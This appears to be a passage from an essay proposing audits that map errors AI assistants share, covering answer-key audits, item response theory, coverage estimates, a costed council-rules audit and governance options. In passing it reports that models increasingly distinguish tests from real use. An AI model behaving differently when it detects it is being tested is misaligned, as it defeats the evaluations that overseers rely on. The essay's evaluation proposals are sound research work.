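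Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, looked for errors in answer keys by finding questions on which models agreed with each other but not with the key. They ran three models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 of these, every readable answer was the same "wrong" option. When any two of the models were both marked wrong, they had picked the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled answers between questions. Models that make the same mistakes will often all choose the same wrong option even when the key is right, so the researchers treat the 134 only as candidates for people to check. An earlier version of their software had copied official answers into the models' records, and fixing that fault multiplied the number of candidates by eleven.

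Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a subtler signal: whether models become more or less likely to match the key as they improve. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each question a curve:

chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases, so very weak models give the official answer with probability c and very strong ones with probability d. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that it is wrong. One flagged question's official answer was that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

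They applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 questions. Excluding matters of opinion, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong answer keys. But GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. A misconception that becomes more common as models improve would produce the same falling curve as a wrong key, and the judging models might share it. This is a realistic worry because more accurate models give the same answer more often when they are wrong.

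Land and Bikel also removed 1,685 questions from the main analysis because all the generative models gave the same answer, which was usually right. They separately examined the questions where that answer was marked wrong, treating them as possible mistakes in the answer key. Someone mapping shared blind spots would want to examine those questions as possible shared errors, and would need outside evidence to tell the two apart.

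One person should establish each answer from a statute, a measurement or a call to the responsible office, and note the date. A second person should repeat the work without seeing the first answer or consulting an AI assistant. Software can help decide what to check first, provided people also check a random sample of what it doesn't flag. OpenAI's engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so their count leaves out any faults in the other 445.

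### Individual answers, family trees and repeated tests

The map needs results for each question, because average scores don't show whether models fail on the same ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* has the most results of this kind, with 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million test items in October 2026. That averages about 11 responses per item, but the distribution is very uneven. One collection contains 1.1 million questions with ungraded answers from a single model, so it can't reveal any shared failures.

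Other collections in the bank are closer to what a map needs. IKP has results for 170 AI systems on factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, and it separates wrong answers from refusals. TUMLU has answers from 30 systems to multiple-choice questions in Turkic languages. A language model graded the IKP answers, so people would need to check a sample of the grades before treating its shared failures as real.

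Results from different laboratories are hard to combine. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on an exam with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another. The paper's common format, which already covers 22,235 models, records who ran a test, what settings they used, and how they accessed the model. Including answers to individual questions is optional. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) would require their release, and its own format also requires the version of the test. Researchers need the version to know which old failures still count after a test is corrected, as FrontierMath was.

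With a well-filled table, researchers can also predict some of the missing entries. Land and Bikel report that their curves predicted withheld responses well. Researchers could therefore test a new model on part of a question set and estimate how it would do on the rest, but only if other models have already answered those questions. The most interesting results for a map would be those that differ from the predictions, for example when two families both miss questions that models of their ability usually answer correctly.

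Counting independent sources also requires a record of which models descend from which. The Substack newsletter manlius describes the Model Atlas, in which Horwitz and colleagues drew public models as a network, with an arrow from each model to those made from it. A model that merges several others has several parents. Horwitz and colleagues started from the parent models that developers had declared on Hugging Face, but many developers had declared none. Researchers can fill some gaps by comparing weights and upload dates, since a close copy uploaded later is probably a descendant.

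That method doesn't work for closed models, whose weights outsiders can't examine, so a company would have to disclose which model its product uses, whether it trained that model on another model's answers, and which search index the product relies on. Testing would still be necessary because, as manlius points out, models with a common ancestor can grow apart in behavior and unrelated models can become alike.

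Finally, researchers should repeat the tests, because an update can change a product within days and an assistant's answers vary from one attempt to the next. An assistant that answers a question wrongly half the time will show no error in 50% of tests that ask the question once, but in only 3% of tests that ask it five times. Researchers should keep some questions the same, to detect change, and replace others, in case developers have trained on them. They should also word questions as ordinary users would and ask them through the ordinary product, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

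### Estimating what nobody has seen

When Wright and colleagues collect claims from a model, they need to know how much of its range they have captured. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. If a birdwatcher has seen every species many times, she has probably missed few, but if she has seen many of them only once, there are probably others she hasn't seen at all. The estimate, which Wright and colleagues take from Chao and Jost, is:

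coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Here n is the number of claims collected, f₁ the number of distinct claims seen exactly once, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 claims, of which 100 appear once and 50 appear twice. The first fraction is 100/1,000, or 0.1, and the second is 99,900/100,000, or 0.999. Their product is 0.0999, so coverage is 1 − 0.0999, or about 90%.

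This means the next claim the model makes has about a 10% chance of being new, not that the researchers have found 90% of the distinct claims. A related estimate, f₁²/(2f₂), suggests that at least 100 are still unseen, each of them rare. The 10% comes almost entirely from f₁/n, Turing's rule, which also predicts how many birthdays a model will get wrong.

The calculation treats each claim as a separate draw, although claims tend to appear together in the same essay. It also depends on recognising repeats. If software fails to match two sentences that make the same claim, it counts two claims seen once each instead of one seen twice, and coverage looks lower than it is.

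The formula can't detect something that no model ever mentions, because coverage measures how well a sample represents what the models would say. If every assistant tells travellers about passports and visas but none mentions the six-month rule, a million more answers could bring coverage close to 100% even though the rule never appears.

Someone else has to supply the claims that the models may all omit. Before looking at any model's answers, an archivist could list 60 facts that matter for understanding a local strike. If the models together mention 45 of them, the other 15 are candidates for shared omissions. The list also allows a rough estimate of the total number of relevant facts, though it is probably too low. If the models gave 300 relevant facts, and we assume that they covered three quarters of all relevant facts, as they did of the archivist's list, the total would be 400. The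 true total is probably higher because famous facts tend to appear on both lists, so the models probably covered a smaller share of all the facts than of the archivist's.

Wikipedia can provide such a list for some languages, but Wright and colleagues had to leave Saudi Arabia out of their comparison of English and local claims because the local-language pages had so little content. Badhe and colleagues note that models do worse on the history of communities whose records were digitised late or unevenly. For these communities, the list may have to come from paper archives, minority-language newspapers or interviews with older residents. A single archivist will have blind spots too, so it would be better to ask several people who learned the history from different sources.

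### One small audit

Council rules for objecting to building applications, like the deadlines the two towns' councils shortened, could be a manageable subject. In a country where councils set their own rules, the auditors would choose 30 councils at random from those that changed a rule in the past two years, and 30 from those that didn't.

For each council they write four specific questions: how long residents have to object, who may object, how to submit an objection, and how to appeal. They also write a broader question about what someone should know before objecting to a neighbour's extension. That makes 300 questions, 240 of them specific. Two people separately work out each answer from the council's current rules and call the planning office if the rules are unclear. Local planning advisers also list up to five facts that a good reply to the broad question should contain.

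The auditors put every question to four assistants from different model families, using the public versions with search turned on. They ask each question three times, on different days, which gives 3,600 replies. If an assistant gives the same answer at least twice, that counts as its settled answer. Two people mark each reply without knowing which assistant wrote it.

The comparison group is 180 adults, three for each council. Each adult gets an hour to answer the same five questions using any source except AI assistants and AI search summaries. Their answers show whether people make the same mistakes as the models, which most studies of shared errors between models can't show.

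| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Establishing the answers (3 hours per council) | 180 |
| Asking the assistants (2 minutes per answer) | 120 |
| Marking (3 minutes per answer, two markers) | 360 |
| Design, recruitment and analysis | 200 |
| Comparison group (1 hour each) | 180 |

At $45 an hour for staff and $20 for participants, the audit would cost about $42,000 plus subscriptions. Wright and colleagues used a smaller program to match the claims in their study because they estimated that using GPT-5 for that step alone would have cost about $44,640.

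The auditors should decide what counts as a shared blind spot before they see any answers. A shared error could reasonably mean that at least three of the four assistants settle on the same wrong answer. A shared gap would be a question on which at least three have no correct settled answer and no three agree. One of the advisers' facts would count as a shared omission if at least three assistants left it out of all three replies to the broad question.

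One shared error could be due to chance, so the map should mark the subject as an area of shared error only if at least 12 of the 240 specific questions (5%) qualify, from at least eight councils. If each assistant were independently wrong on a fifth of the questions, three or more would be wrong on the same question in six or seven of the 240 cases, and they would give the same wrong answer less often than that. Requiring at least eight councils makes it less likely that a single bad web page caused most of the errors.

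The results then need weighting, because councils that recently changed a rule make up a much larger share of the sample than of the country. Suppose ten of the 12 shared errors concern councils that changed a rule and two concern the others, giving shared-error rates of 8.3% and 1.7%. If a tenth of the country's councils had changed a rule, the national rate would be about 2.3%. The map should give all three figures, since a resident of a town with a new rule needs the 8.3% figure.

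The comparison group would help explain the errors. If residents find the right deadline on the council's website, the assistants are failing to find or use a page that exists. If residents also give the old deadline, the council should correct its page to help everyone. If the audit finds no shared errors, the true rate could still be a little over 1% with a sample like this, so the map should record "none found" together with the number of questions.

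### Who could run it

Developers are in the best position to begin. They have the logs, know what they trained each model on, and can test a model before its release. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, argue that AI systems people rely on for knowledge should have competence that others can verify and technical records of where information came from. But each company sees only its own users' questions and has little reason to publish a list of its failures. Funding can create a conflict of interest even when an outside group runs the test. Epoch AI, for example, discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

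Government safety institutes have technical staff and, in some cases, early access to models. They focus mostly on more dramatic dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would be hard to persuade them to study errors about planning deadlines, although errors about medicines or elections might fit their work better.

The European Commission has legal powers that the others lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it request access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It may use Article 92 to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide systemic risks. A false medical claim in several widely used models might qualify as such a risk, but an error about a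 small town's deadline almost certainly would not. Article 92 also applies to models, but some of the failures that voters encountered came from the search tools and instructions that companies add to them.

Universities could run the small audit now, because it doesn't require usage logs or model weights. They could work with libraries and local newspapers, whose staff know what the assistants leave out. But universities can't find out on their own how many people ask each question or which closed models are related. The most practical arrangement is probably for universities to run the tests and publish the results, for developers to supply question counts, and for regulators, where the law allows, to require records of which models were derived from which.

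### Objections to the map

At about $42,000 a subject, a single round covering 1,000 subjects would cost $42 million, and the results would start going out of date immediately, so no one should try to map everything. The money would be best spent on subjects that many people ask about, where a mistake does serious harm and experience is slow to expose it, such as drug doses or pension rules. Later rounds would be cheaper because the auditors could reuse the questions and recheck only the answers that might have changed.

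A deeper objection is that many questions have no agreed answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, a textbook chapter, points out that the way researchers combine several people's judgements determines whose judgements count. If nine markers from the capital outvote one from the region concerned, the map could list the regional account as an error. For disputed matters, the map should record which accounts each assistant gives, as Pan and colleagues did with conflicting sources, and leave open which are true. This won't satisfy people who think one side is lying, and somebody still has to decide which disputes are genuine. A government that ran the map alone could use that decision to label its critics mistaken.

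Developers might also fix only what the map tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* gives the example of a corporate transparency index whose scores rose sharply after the first edition because companies had learned which disclosures counted. If a developer corrects 240 planning answers and nothing else, the map will show an improvement even though most residents see none. Keeping half the questions secret would expose this, since scores would rise only on the published half.

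Publishing the map carries a risk, because a list of subjects on which every assistant is ignorant would help anyone who wants to plant false pages for them to find, as the Pravda network already tries to do. Mapmakers could borrow a practice from computer security, where researchers often tell a company about a flaw before they tell the public. They could publish the broad subject and the failure rates immediately, but hold back the exact questions until the council, archive or health service concerned has put a reliable page online. The delay needs a fixed limit, because until the details appear, residents with a deadline to meet can't know that the assistants' answers are wrong.
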